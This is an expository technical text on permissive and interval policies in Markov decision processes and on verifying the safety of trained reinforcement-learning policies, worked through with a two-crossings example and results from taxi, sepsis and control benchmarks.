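A neural network usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero. The policy's set of possible actions is then every action the MDP enables, so its range is that of the whole MDP. Gross and Spieker describe the whole-MDP results in their tests as bounds that don't reflect the performance of the trained policy. To get a narrower range, a designer would have to exclude some actions outright, for example by forbidding those whose probability is below a cut-off.

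### Why a permissive policy is not a uniform distribution

The set {fast, slow} allows both actions without fixing how often each is taken. A simulator with no better information might choose each half of the time, but interpreting the set that way would turn the unsafe permissive policy for the crossings into a safe stochastic one.

A permissive policy does not specify how often each allowed action is taken. A driver who is late or an agent trained for speed may go fast every time. The choice can also depend on the run so far, which a fixed distribution in each state rules out. The range of probabilities does not show which values are likely, so its midpoint is not an estimate of the risk.

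The difference in probability can be as large as 1. Take a state with two actions, *wait*, which leaves the agent where it is, and *go*, which takes it to the goal. Suppose the agent chooses *go* with a fixed probability p > 0 at every step. The probability that it reaches the goal within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This tends to 1 as n grows, so with unlimited time the agent reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is. With p = 0.01, the probability is about 0.63 after 100 steps and above 0.9999 after 1,000.

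Under the permissive policy that allows both actions, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal is 0, because an agent can comply by always waiting and never reach it. An agent that goes at once also complies, and it reaches the goal with probability 1. The range is therefore 0 to 1, the same as if nothing were known about the state.

The word "fixed" is essential here. Suppose an agent chooses *go* with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. It never rules out either action, yet the probability that it waits forever is (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2. A learning agent that gradually stops trying an action could behave similarly.

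A guarantee of 0 is needlessly pessimistic if the designer knows that no sensible user would wait forever, but the designer can then put this knowledge into the specification. Any positive minimum probability for *go* that holds at every step raises the guarantee from 0 to 1. Dräger and colleagues use the same two-action model in a proof, where they forbid *wait* at random with a small probability ε each time. The agent then has to go with probability at least ε at every step, so it reaches the goal with probability 1. This requires ε > 0, because with ε = 0 the agent could still wait forever.

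If *go* leads to a crash instead of the goal, the same probabilities now apply to crashing. Any fixed positive chance of choosing *go* makes a crash certain, and the permissive policy's worst-case crash probability is also 1, so the uniform reading happens to give the right answer.

### Bounds for permissive policies made from trained ones

Designers don't have to write the sets of actions by hand, because they can also derive them from a trained policy. *COOL-MC*, the 2022 paper that introduced the verification tool of that name, does this by ignoring the exact value of one feature of the state. A state is a pair (q, i), where i is the value of that feature, such as a taxi's fuel level, and q is everything else. The user divides the possible values of i into groups. The permissive policy then allows, in state (q, i), every action that the trained policy π would take for some value in the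 same group:

τ(q, i) = the union of the actions π(q, k), over all k in the same group as i.

COOL-MC builds the smaller MDP, and Storm computes its minimum and maximum.

The example is a taxi with a tank that holds 10 units of fuel. It has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel, each time picking up a passenger and driving to a destination. Two neural networks were trained for this task, one for 37,000 episodes and one for 60,000. The whole MDP has 8,576 states, and the policy trained for longer reaches 252 of them. That policy completes both jobs with probability 1 and runs out of fuel with probability 0.

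These figures assume that the taxi has an exact fuel reading. If the real vehicle lacks an exact sensor, the user can group levels 8, 9 and 10. At any of these levels, the taxi may then take any action the trained policy would take at one of the three. Grouping only 9 and 10 brings the minimum and maximum closer together. In general, the range narrows as the group gets smaller, which follows from the containment property because a smaller group never allows more actions. If each level is its own group, only the trained policy is left and the range is a single number.

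The trained policy always complies with the permissive policy made from it, so its own probabilities lie within the range. For the taxi with the longer training, this shows without any calculation that some compliant policy completes both jobs with certainty and that some compliant policy never runs out of fuel. These are the best possible results, so the analysis is needed only for the worst case.

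COOL-MC can also model an imprecise sensor by feature remapping. For example, the taxi can read every fuel level from 6 to 10 as 6 and then act as the trained policy would at level 6. The result is an ordinary deterministic policy with a single probability. Remapping suits a sensor with a known, constant error, whereas grouping suits one whose error may change from step to step. The remapped policy complies with the permissive policy that groups levels 6 to 10, so its probability lies within the permissive policy's range of probabilities. That range may be wide, because it also covers sensor errors that always come at the worst moment.

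### All treatments compared with one trained policy

In his study of sepsis treatment, Gross computed the range of probabilities over a whole MDP and the exact value for one policy. The MDP has 717 states, nearly all of which stand for groups of similar patients. It has 25 actions, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Every action is available in every state, so the whole MDP corresponds to the permissive policy that allows every action.

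The probability of survival in this model ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751 over all policies. If nobody restricts the treatment, the guaranteed survival probability is only 0.633. Gross's trained policy reaches the best possible value, 0.8751, leaving a 0.1249 probability of death. The Markov chain under this policy has the same 717 states as the full MDP, but only 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821.

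Treatment has only a limited effect on some other outcomes. The probability that a patient at some point has both severe organ dysfunction and high lactate, a sign of metabolic distress, is between 0.2047 and 0.4145, so even the best policy in the model leaves about half of the worst-case risk.

Other questions have informative answers only for a particular policy. The trained policy gives a patient the highest dose of both treatments at some point with probability 0.1029. Over all policies, this probability would range from 0 to 1, because a doctor could give the highest doses immediately or never.

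To train the agent, Gross also computed the set of all optimal actions in each state, and a shield replaced any choice outside that set with a random action from it. These sets form a permissive policy. If every treatment eventually ends in survival or death, each policy that complies with this permissive policy has a survival probability of 0.8751. A permissive policy can allow several actions in a state and still have a single probability, provided that those actions are equally good.

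The trained policy matches the optimum in the model, but that doesn't make it reliable outside the model. The previous fluid dose was its most important input in 93.4% of the states, ahead of anything about the patient's current condition. Gross warns that relying on the previous dose could fail where dosing history and condition are less closely linked than in the training data. The data come from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and the model is a benchmark for algorithms, so none of these probabilities should guide treatment.

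### Combining policies that behave alike

Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when several models make the same predictions but rely on different inputs. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) look for the same effect in policies and combine the policies they find into a permissive one.

In one experiment, researchers trained 100 neural networks to imitate an optimal policy for a taxi with five jobs. Of these, 82 behaved identically and completed all five jobs with probability 1. The researchers then tested five networks that relied on different inputs, using more jobs than the networks had seen in training. They also tested a majority vote of the five networks and a permissive policy that allows any action chosen by at least one of them.

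| Number of jobs | Probability of success, five separate policies | Majority vote | Best policy that complies with the permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 for all | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0 to 0.23 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0 for all | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 for all | 0 | 1.0 |

Gross and colleagues describe only the permissive policy's best case when they conclude that it "achieved 100% success" across all these changes and outperformed both the individual policies and the vote. Each of the five policies complies with the permissive policy, and with seven or more jobs at least one of them is certain to fail. The guaranteed probability of success is therefore 0 for seven or more jobs and at most 0.5 for six. It is 1 only for five jobs, because the five policies then always choose the same action.

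The best case is still useful because the smaller MDP is easier to search. It has 6,209 states and 12,149 transitions, compared with 72,064 and 335,544 in the original. A planner can use a model checker to find a successful policy in it with far less memory, then give the taxi that policy. A taxi that merely stays within the allowed actions doesn't have that policy's guarantee.

The results for nine and ten jobs also show that the permissive policy includes more than the five policies it came from. All five always fail, but a combination that follows one of them in some states and another in others always succeeds. Combining policies can also increase the risk. Fast-slow and slow-fast are both safe at the two crossings, with a risk of 0.1 each. A permissive policy that allows every action chosen by either of them also allows fast-fast, which has a risk of 0.19.

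## Policies known only within bounds: intervals and disturbed inputs

A permissive policy does not restrict how often the agent takes each allowed action. Engineers often know more than this, but not the exact probabilities. For example, they may know that an agent goes fast at each crossing with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A policy known only within such bounds assigns each state a set of probability distributions, and the agent may use any distribution in the set.

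### Between one distribution and a free choice

Intervals define the simplest sets of this kind. For each state s and action a, a lower bound L(s, a) and an upper bound U(s, a) limit the probability of taking a in s. A memoryless stochastic policy π complies if L(s, a) ≤ π(a | s) ≤ U(s, a) for every state and action.

The largest risk again solves Bellman equations, but the maximum now runs over distributions instead of single actions. To find the worst distribution in a state, a verifier gives every action its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest action until it reaches its upper bound. Anything left over goes to the next riskiest action, and so on.

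At the second crossing, the worst distribution assigns probability 0.6 to going fast, which gives a risk of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. At the first crossing, going fast then has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.154, and going slow has a risk of 0.06. The largest risk is therefore 0.6 × 0.154 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.1164. With probability 0.4 of going fast at both crossings, the same calculation gives the smallest risk, 0.0784.

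| Probability of going fast at each crossing | Risk |
|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0.0975 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0784 to 0.1164 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.0199 to 0.1719 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.19 |

The top and bottom rows show the two limiting cases. When the lower and upper bounds coincide for every action, only one distribution remains, so the policy is an ordinary stochastic one. The policy is permissive when every allowed action has the interval from 0 to 1 and every other action has probability 0, because the bounds then don't restrict how often it chooses each allowed action.

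Intervals are especially useful for neural networks with a softmax output. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, but an upper bound of 0.01 on the probability of a dangerous action can still keep the risk low.

### Grouping the states of a neural policy

Intervals arise when the state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed. A verifier can't query the network in infinitely many states, so it groups them into regions. Within a region, the network's probability of taking an action varies from state to state, and lower and upper bounds on that probability form an interval.

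Bacci and Parker (2022) turn this idea into a verification method in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), modelled the grouped states as an ordinary MDP. That was enough for policies that pick one action per state, even if the action sometimes fails, but stochastic policies also need intervals.

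In this model of execution, there are finitely many actions and the environment responds deterministically, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The policy passes if, from every start state, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps is at most a given threshold.

The grouped model is an interval MDP, in which transitions have probability intervals instead of single probabilities. Each region is a state. Bacci and Parker divide each region into parts where the network behaves similarly. Choosing a part replaces choosing an action, because the true state could lie in any part. The bounds on the network's action probabilities within a part become intervals on the transitions to the next regions.

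The verifier then takes the maximum over both the parts and the probabilities inside the intervals. Bacci and Parker prove that this maximum is never below the true failure probability. The maximum covers the real behaviour because, at each step, the options include the part that contains the true state and the network's true probabilities in that state.

To bound the network's probabilities, they use mixed-integer linear programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Their networks consist of neurons that output either zero or their input, and a variable equal to 0 or 1 records which of the two applies. The program finds the largest and smallest score that the network gives each action in the region. The upper bound on an action's probability then combines its own largest score with the smallest scores of the other actions. (The printed formula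 has 1 minus the smallest score, which looks like a misprint.)

These bounds can be loose. Suppose the scores for fast and slow both range from 0 to 0.405 within a region. Since e^0.405 is about 1.5, the probability of going fast is at most 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6 and at least 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. But if the two scores are equal at every point, the true probability is 0.5 throughout. With the same region at both crossings, the verifier would compute a risk of up to 0.1164 and reject a policy whose true risk is 0.0975. Loose bounds cause false alarms like this, but they never make an unsafe policy pass.

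Smaller parts give tighter bounds but make the model larger. Bacci and Parker keep splitting a part until no action's interval is wider than a chosen limit. Before each split, they query the network at 1,000 random points. If an action's sampled probabilities already differ by more than the limit, the part needs splitting and the program can skip the slow exact calculation. The program then splits the part along the line that best separates points where an action has a high probability from points where it has a low probability.

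They tested networks trained with PPO on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing by hitting it with a paddle, controlling a car that must not run into the car ahead, and balancing a pendulum upright. The table shows some of the results. Merging means that the program reuses an earlier region whenever a new one lies entirely inside it, and an octagon is a region that can also have diagonal sides.

| Task and number of steps | Widest interval allowed | Regions | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
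|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 | 0.1 | rectangles, merged | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, 20 | 0.1 | rectangles | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, 20 | 0.1 | octagons, merged | 0 | 33 |
| Car, 7 | 0.5 | rectangles, merged | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car, 7 | 0.33 | octagons, merged | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car, 7 | 0.33 | octagons | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum, 6 | 0.5 | rectangles, merged | 0.057 | 71 |

The analysis with octagons proves that the ball can't stop bouncing within 20 steps, so the 0.63 in the top row comes entirely from the grouping. The bound for the car covers only seven steps, which is a short drive. It falls by a factor of 20 between the coarsest and the finest settings, and the table doesn't show how much further it could fall. Most of the step counts are the largest that Bacci and Parker could check in three hours.

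Some of this computation is unavoidable. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), exact verification over a region can take exponentially many calls to the verifier, because the underlying problem is NP-hard. The survey also describes methods that scale better, but they only bound the probability of an unsafe action within a region and do not guarantee that every state in it is safe.

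### Splitting groups where the worst case is not real

A high upper bound can mean that the policy is dangerous or only that the regions are too coarse. To help distinguish these cases, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) also compute a lower bound in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Their networks are deterministic policies, the state variables are integers, the environment is probabilistic, and the time horizon is unbounded.

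States that satisfy exactly the same predicates, which are conditions such as x + y ≤ 1, form a group. A group allows an action if the network picks that action in at least one of the group's states. This makes the deterministic policy permissive on the groups, much as when *COOL-MC* groups fuel levels. The maximum risk in the grouped model is an upper bound on the deterministic policy's risk.

If this bound exceeds the threshold, the program takes the worst case in the grouped model and collects its most likely paths to a bad state until their total probability also exceeds the threshold. It then checks whether these paths are possible in the ungrouped model. A path may be impossible in the environment, or the network may pick a different action somewhere along it. Every path may also be possible while no single start state allows all of them, so their probabilities can't be added. In each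 case, the program adds predicates that split the groups responsible and tries again. If the paths pass the checks, their total probability is a lower bound on the risk.

Vinzent and colleagues ran the method on 32 combinations of a network and a planning problem, such as stacking blocks, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory each. It finished on 16. For one policy that stacks four blocks, it placed the risk between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. In 10 of the 16 finished cases, the policy fails with a probability of at least 0.95. In 10 of the unfinished cases, the bounds were still 0.1 and 1 when the time or memory ran out, which is close to no information. General-purpose model checkers solved only one of the 32 when the network was written into the model.

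### Disturbed observations

So far, the uncertainty has come from the verifier's grouping. A faulty sensor or an attacker can create similar uncertainty in a running agent by making it act on a reading that differs from the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models this with a set B(s) of readings that the agent may receive in state s, such as all values within the sensor's margin of error.

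A wrong reading r changes the agent's action to π(r), but it doesn't move the agent. As *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) points out, the next state still depends on the true state, so its distribution is P(s, π(r), ·). All that the disturbance can do is select an action from the set

Ω(s) = { π(r) : r in B(s) }.

These sets form a permissive policy, provided that every action in them is enabled in s.

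Gross, Simão and colleagues carry out this analysis for trained networks in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022). They let one feature of the state deviate by at most ε, collect the actions the network would take, and use Storm to find the worst probability in the resulting MDP. They call a policy (ε, α)-robust if no such disturbance changes the probability by more than α.

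One policy drives a taxi that, with correct readings, never runs out of fuel while carrying a passenger. If the fuel reading can be wrong by up to two units, the worst-case probability of running out with a passenger aboard is 1. In a stock-trading task, an error of one unit in the selling price raises the worst-case probability of bankruptcy from 0 to 0.81. The checks took between 2 and 65 seconds.

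Gross and colleagues also tried specific attacks under the same limits. Their own attack raised the two probabilities only to 0.25 and 0.08, and a standard attack didn't raise them at all. An engineer who tested the taxi only against these attacks would badly underestimate its worst case.

The worst case covers only the disturbances in B(s). In a power-grid task, a disturbance of one feature could raise the probability of a blackout by at most 0.95, while an attack on the whole observation raised it by 0.98. Retraining has a similar limit. When Gross and colleagues retrained the taxi to withstand their attack on one feature, that attack stopped working, but attacks on each of the other features now had the largest possible effect.

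### When the worst case is exact

The maximum over Ω is exactly the risk when the attacker knows the true state, the policy and the model, and can choose a new reading from B(s) at every step. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows that, once the policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is an MDP whose actions are the readings. A memoryless deterministic attack is therefore optimal. Every action in Ω(s) results from some reading in B(s), so the attacker can bring about the worst compliant policy.

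Suppose a sensor should read 4 at the first crossing and 6 at the second, and a badly trained network goes slow at every reading except 5, where it goes fast. With correct readings, the risk is 0. If each reading can be wrong by up to 1, either action is possible at each crossing, and the worst-case risk is 0.19. An ordinary sensor error is usually less harmful than this worst case.

- If the error is constant, the agent can go fast at only one crossing. An error of +1 affects the first crossing and an error of −1 the second, so the risk is at most 0.1.
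- If each reading is independently too low, correct or too high with probability one third each, the agent goes fast with probability 1/3 at each crossing. This is a stochastic policy with a risk of about 0.066.
- If engineers know only that each error occurs with probability at most 0.5, whatever happened before, they have an interval policy with a risk of at most 0.0975.

At the threshold of 0.1, the permissive analysis rejects the agent in all three cases, although the agent is safe in each. The extra pessimism is justified if the errors might be deliberate. Otherwise, a designer who knows how the sensor fails should include that knowledge in the model.

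*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) searches for the largest change in a sensor's error probabilities that still keeps a policy's worst-case risk within a threshold. Allowing larger changes never improves the worst case, so the method can use binary search. The same search works for an interval policy. If an agent should go fast with probability 0.4 at each crossing, the true probability can exceed 0.4 by about 0.113 before the risk passes the threshold.

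### Errors in the model of the environment

All these results assume the environment behaves as modelled. The permissive policy that allows both actions at the first crossing and only the slow one at the second has a highest risk of exactly 0.1. If a fast crossing really fails with probability 0.12, the highest risk is 0.12 and the guarantee is false, even though the agent never takes a forbidden action.

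An error in the policy and an error in the environment can have the same effect on the risk. An agent that goes fast with probability 0.5 has a risk of 0.1164 if fast crossings fail with probability 0.12. So does an agent that goes fast with probability 0.6 if they fail with probability 0.1. But the two errors need different remedies: restricting the agent's actions for the first, and estimating the failure rate better for the second.

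Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, distinguishes two ways to model uncertain transition probabilities. If engineers know only the set of possible values, they can ask for a guarantee that holds for all of them. If they also have a probability distribution over the values, they can ask for a guarantee that holds with high probability.

An interval MDP gives ranges for transition probabilities, so the intervals describe the environment instead of the policy. A permissive policy is then safe only if the risk stays within the threshold for every compliant policy and every admissible transition probability. If fast crossings fail with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, the only permissive policy that meets the threshold of 0.1 is the one that always goes slow.

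Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, give an example in which uncertainty rules out only some of the actions. A robot can try to reach its goal with one fast move, which succeeds with probability 0.78, or with two medium moves. The true probabilities may differ from the stated ones by up to ε. With ε = 0.1 and a required success probability of 0.65, only the fast move is allowed, because its worst case is 0.68, while the uncertainty affects both moves of the medium route. Reducing ε to 0.05 or lowering the requirement to 0.6 makes both options acceptable.

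Allowing more actions also makes a guarantee depend on more of the model. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021) notes that under a deterministic policy, only the transitions in the induced chain matter. If an agent always crosses slowly, for example, an error in the failure rate of fast crossings doesn't affect its guarantee. A guarantee for a permissive policy requires correct probabilities, or at least correct intervals, for every action the policy allows.

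Intervals can give too pessimistic a guarantee when several probabilities depend on the same unknown. Wind from an unknown direction might make one crossing riskier and the other safer, but separate intervals allow the worst value at both at once. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore also covers parameters that several actions share.

Another agent needs a different model because it chooses its moves and can react to what has happened. Dräger and colleagues represent it as a second player in a stochastic game, as in their two-robot example. When a verifier checks a permissive policy, it takes a single maximum over both players' choices, which can also include any uncertain transition probabilities.

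Neither intervals nor a second player protects against a danger that the model leaves out. If slow crossings fail with probability 0.01 but the model sets this probability to 0, going fast and then slow has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is above the threshold even if the 0.1 for fast crossings is exactly right.

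## When a largest safe set of actions exists

The policies fast-slow and slow-fast are both safe at the two crossings, but a permissive policy that allows every action either of them takes is unsafe. If all safe permissive policies could be merged into a single safe one, the merged policy would rule out only unsafe behaviour, and a designer wouldn't have to choose between safe policies.

A safe permissive policy is maximally permissive if every safe policy complies with it. Compliance here concerns only the states a policy can reach, since it may do anything in the others. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) defines the term this way for games between a system and its environment. For absolute safety, a maximally permissive policy exists if any safe policy does. For a positive threshold, or for reaching a goal, one may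 not exist.

### Absolute safety

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) describes the construction for safety games, in which one player tries to keep a play away from forbidden positions and an opponent tries to force it into one. In an MDP, chance replaces the opponent. The construction begins with the graph procedure for the smallest risk, which starts with all states that are not bad and repeatedly removes any state where every action could lead outside the remaining set. In each state of the final set W, the permissive policy allows every action whose possible next states all lie in W.

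If the initial state drops out, no policy is absolutely safe.

Suppose the agent cannot go slow at the second crossing, but can turn back at the first and go home. The procedure removes the second crossing from W because its only action can lead to a crash. It then forbids going slow at the first crossing because that leads to the second, even though a slow crossing itself never fails. The first crossing stays in W because the agent can turn back, which is the only action allowed there.

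The resulting permissive policy is safe because no allowed action leads out of W, and W contains no bad state. Every safe policy also complies with it, which can be shown by taking the removed states in the order of their removal. From the first, every action has some chance of leading to a bad state. From the second, every action has some chance of leading to a bad state or to the first removed state. The same reasoning applies to each later state, so every policy has a positive risk from every removed state, even if it randomises or remembers the whole run. A policy with zero risk therefore never enters a removed state. It takes only actions whose next states all lie in W, and these are exactly the allowed actions.

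The computation is fast in theory. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a running time for safety games proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Wen and colleagues computed maximally permissive policies for a robot that moves on a square grid and must never collide with another robot. This took 0.1 seconds on a 3-by-3 grid and 300 seconds on a 10-by-10 grid, where the restricted game had 19,440 states. Their tool also handles more complex requirements, which may explain some of the time.

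If a slow crossing can also fail, even once in a million attempts, neither crossing is allowed and no safe policy exists. A designer then has to accept a positive threshold for the probability of failure.

### Why merging fails at a positive threshold

At the threshold of 0.1, a policy can safely allow fast at either crossing as long as it allows only slow at the other. A maximally permissive policy would have to allow fast at both, which raises the highest risk to 0.19. So no maximally permissive policy exists here, at least among policies that don't depend on the past.

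*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example with a threshold of 0.3. The agent chooses between actions a and b in one state and between c and d in another. Choosing a and c leads to the bad state with probability 0.36, while the other three combinations are safe. But merging the three safe combinations allows all four actions, so the agent can again choose a and c.

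A check that considers one state at a time can't detect this conflict. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a restriction that allows an action if the agent could still stay safe with a high enough probability over a fixed number of steps. If the required probability is 0.9, the restriction allows fast at both crossings, as does the naive construction that Tang and colleagues describe. The paper acknowledges that the agent may reach states where the guarantee no longer holds. In those states, the restriction allows only actions close to the safest one available.

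Even without a largest safe set, there are *maximal* ones, to which no action can be added without making them unsafe. Starting from any safe permissive policy, a program can add one action at a time, keep each addition that passes the safety check, and stop when none does. Junges and colleagues use this method in their experiments and call the results "locally maximal". In the crossings example, the result depends on the crossing at which the program first tries to add the action "fast".

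Their formal definition of "maximal" is different. Under it, a permissive policy is maximal if every safe policy complies with it, even if some unsafe policies comply too. A policy that allows every action is therefore always maximal. The table applies both meanings to the crossings.

| Allowed at the first crossing | Allowed at the second crossing | Safe? | Safe, and nothing can be added? | Contains every safe deterministic policy? |
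|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | yes | no | no |
| fast, slow | slow | yes | yes | no |
| slow | fast, slow | yes | yes | no |
| fast, slow | fast, slow | no | no | yes |

A maximally permissive policy would need a yes in every column.

There can be a very large number of maximal sets. With twenty crossings and a threshold of 0.62, the agent can go fast nine times but not ten. Each choice of nine crossings gives a different maximal set, so there are 167,960 of them. A designer who wants the best one needs a further criterion. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) and the work of Dräger and colleagues, for example, score the actions a set blocks.

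Another way to describe all the safe deterministic policies is to list the minimal combinations of choices that break the threshold, meaning those that no longer break it if any one choice is left out. For the original two crossings, the list has one entry, going fast at both. But Junges and colleagues prove that the list can grow exponentially with the number of states. For the twenty crossings, it has 184,756 entries, one for each set of ten crossings taken fast.

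### A function that certifies safety

A designer can still prove that a particular permissive policy is safe by assigning a number f(s) to each state s. This function has to meet three conditions:

- f(s) ≥ 1 in every bad state
- f(s) ≥ 0 in every other state
- f(s₀) ≤ λ, where s₀ is the initial state and λ is the threshold

The permissive policy then allows the actions that do not raise the expected value of f:

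τ(s) = the set of enabled actions a with Σ P(s, a, t) · f(t) ≤ f(s), where the sum runs over all next states t.

If every state that is not bad keeps at least one action, this permissive policy is safe. (In bad states, it can allow anything, because the run has already failed.)

Suppose the agent follows any compliant policy, and each run stops when it first enters a bad state. No allowed action raises the expected value of f, and neither does choosing at random between allowed actions, because this only averages their values. After n steps, the expected value is therefore still at most f(s₀), which is at most λ. Since f is at least 1 in bad states and at least 0 everywhere else, the probability of having entered a bad state within n steps is no greater than this expected value, so it is also at most λ. This is true for every n, so the probability of ever entering a bad state is at most λ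 too.

The value f(s) works like a risk budget for an agent in state s. At the crossings, f is 1 in the crashed state and 0 on the far side, which leaves two values of f to choose. The table lists each action with the expected value of f after taking it.

| f at the first and second crossing | First crossing | Second crossing | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | fast 0.1, slow 0 | fast 0.1, slow 0 | both at the first, slow at the second |
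| 0.1 and 0.1 | fast 0.19, slow 0.1 | fast 0.1, slow 0 | slow at the first, both at the second |

For example, with the values 0.1 and 0.1, going fast at the first crossing gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is above the budget of 0.1, so the policy forbids it. The two functions produce exactly the two maximal sets. Allowing both actions everywhere would need the values 0.19 and 0.1, which would put the initial state above the threshold.

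Every safe permissive policy has such a function. Let f(s) be the highest risk from s under the permissive policy. By the Bellman equations, no allowed action raises the expected value of f, and f(s₀) ≤ λ because the policy is safe. The function may also permit further actions, but these can't make the policy unsafe. Searching for safe permissive policies is therefore the same as searching for suitable functions. Junges and colleagues do this with a solver, using one unknown number per state, constrained so that the numbers form such a function, and one true-or-false variable for each action.

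When the threshold is above zero, raising f in one state lets the agent do more there, but it also raises the expected value of every action that may lead there, so the policy may have to forbid some of those actions in earlier states. At threshold zero, this conflict disappears. The initial state has the value 0, so an allowed action there can lead only to other states with the value 0, and the same holds at every later step.

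### Minimum-risk actions and the problem with goals

If any safe policy exists, we can take f(s) to be the minimum risk from s over all policies. This f is 1 in the bad states and at most λ in the initial state. By the Bellman equations for the minimum risk, the actions that don't raise the expected value of f are exactly those that attain the minimum, and every state has at least one.

Allowing all minimum-risk actions at once is therefore safe, and every compliant policy has exactly the minimum risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses these actions as a fallback when its shields block an agent's choice.

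Suppose each crossing has two slow routes that each fail with probability 0.01 and a fast one that fails with probability 0.1. The agent can pick either slow route at either crossing, and its risk is always 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

The result doesn't extend to actions that are merely close to the minimum, because small increases in risk can add up over many steps. In the original example, going fast adds only 0.1 to the risk of each crossing compared with going slow, but twenty fast crossings have a total risk of about 0.88.

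The matching claim about goals is false, because allowing all the actions with the highest probability of reaching the goal does not guarantee that probability. In the state with the actions *wait* and *go*, both actions attain the maximum of 1, but an agent that always waits never reaches the goal.

The proof for bad states doesn't carry over to goals because a run can continue forever without reaching the goal. If g(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s, the allowed actions keep the expected value of g constant. In the waiting example, this value stays at 1 forever, although the run never leaves a state that is not the goal. Value left in such states counts as success that may never happen, whereas in a risk calculation, value left in states that are not bad only makes the bound more cautious.

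The claim does hold if every compliant policy is certain to end either in the goal or in a state from which no policy can reach the goal. The contribution of all other states to the expected value of g then tends to 0, so the expected value tends to the probability of success. The guarantee for the optimal treatments in Gross's sepsis model depends on this condition.

### What memory changes

So far, the allowed actions have depended only on the current state. In the crossings example, a rule with memory can limit the agent to one fast crossing per run. The agent may choose either action at the first crossing, but may go fast at the second only if it went slow at the first.

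| Policy | Risk | Complies if fast is allowed only at the first crossing? | Complies if fast is allowed only at the second crossing? | Complies with "at most one fast crossing"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow-slow | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| fast-slow | 0.1 | yes | no | yes |
| slow-fast | 0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| fast-fast | 0.19 | no | no | no |
| fast with probability 0.5 at each | 0.0975 | no | no | no |

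The rule is safe and covers all three safe deterministic policies, which no safe memoryless set does. It becomes memoryless in a larger MDP whose state records whether the agent has already gone fast. The second crossing then becomes two states with separate budgets. The certificate function is 0.1 at the first crossing, 0.1 at the second if the agent has not yet gone fast, and 0 at the second if it has.

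Memory can't fix the exception in the last row of the table. The half-and-half policy is safe, but the rule excludes it because it sometimes goes fast twice. A rule that lists the allowed actions for each history could include it only by allowing fast after fast, and then an agent could go fast both times on every run. In other MDPs, a rule with memory may also have to exclude some safe deterministic policies, because an agent's risk can depend on what it would have done on paths it didn't take, as Heck and colleagues prove for shields.

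A budget that also accounts for the agent's probabilities can admit the half-and-half policy. In *ProSh* (2025), a policy keeps a risk budget in memory and assigns a share to each possible action, so that the average share does not exceed the current budget. For the half-and-half policy, the agent can assign 0.145 to going fast at the first crossing and 0.05 to going slow, for an average of 0.0975, which is within the initial budget of 0.1. Going fast uses 0.1 of its share immediately, and the remaining 0.045 is enough for a budget of 0.05 in the 90% of cases where the agent gets across. A budget of 0.05 is exactly what the agent needs to go fast with probability 0.5 at the second crossing.

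The agent gains this flexibility by committing to probabilities, which a permissive policy does not require.

### Reaching a goal

A rule with memory can let the agent wait up to k times before requiring it to go. For any number k, every policy that follows this rule reaches the goal with probability 1. But merging the rules for all k removes the limit, so the agent can wait forever.

This example doesn't even have a maximal rule, because any rule that guarantees the goal must forbid waiting after some number of waits, and the designer could always have allowed one more. Wen and colleagues use a similar game to show why this matters for rewards. If the agent earns a reward each time it waits, a higher limit on the number of waits always allows more reward, but waiting forever violates the requirement, so there is no best limit.

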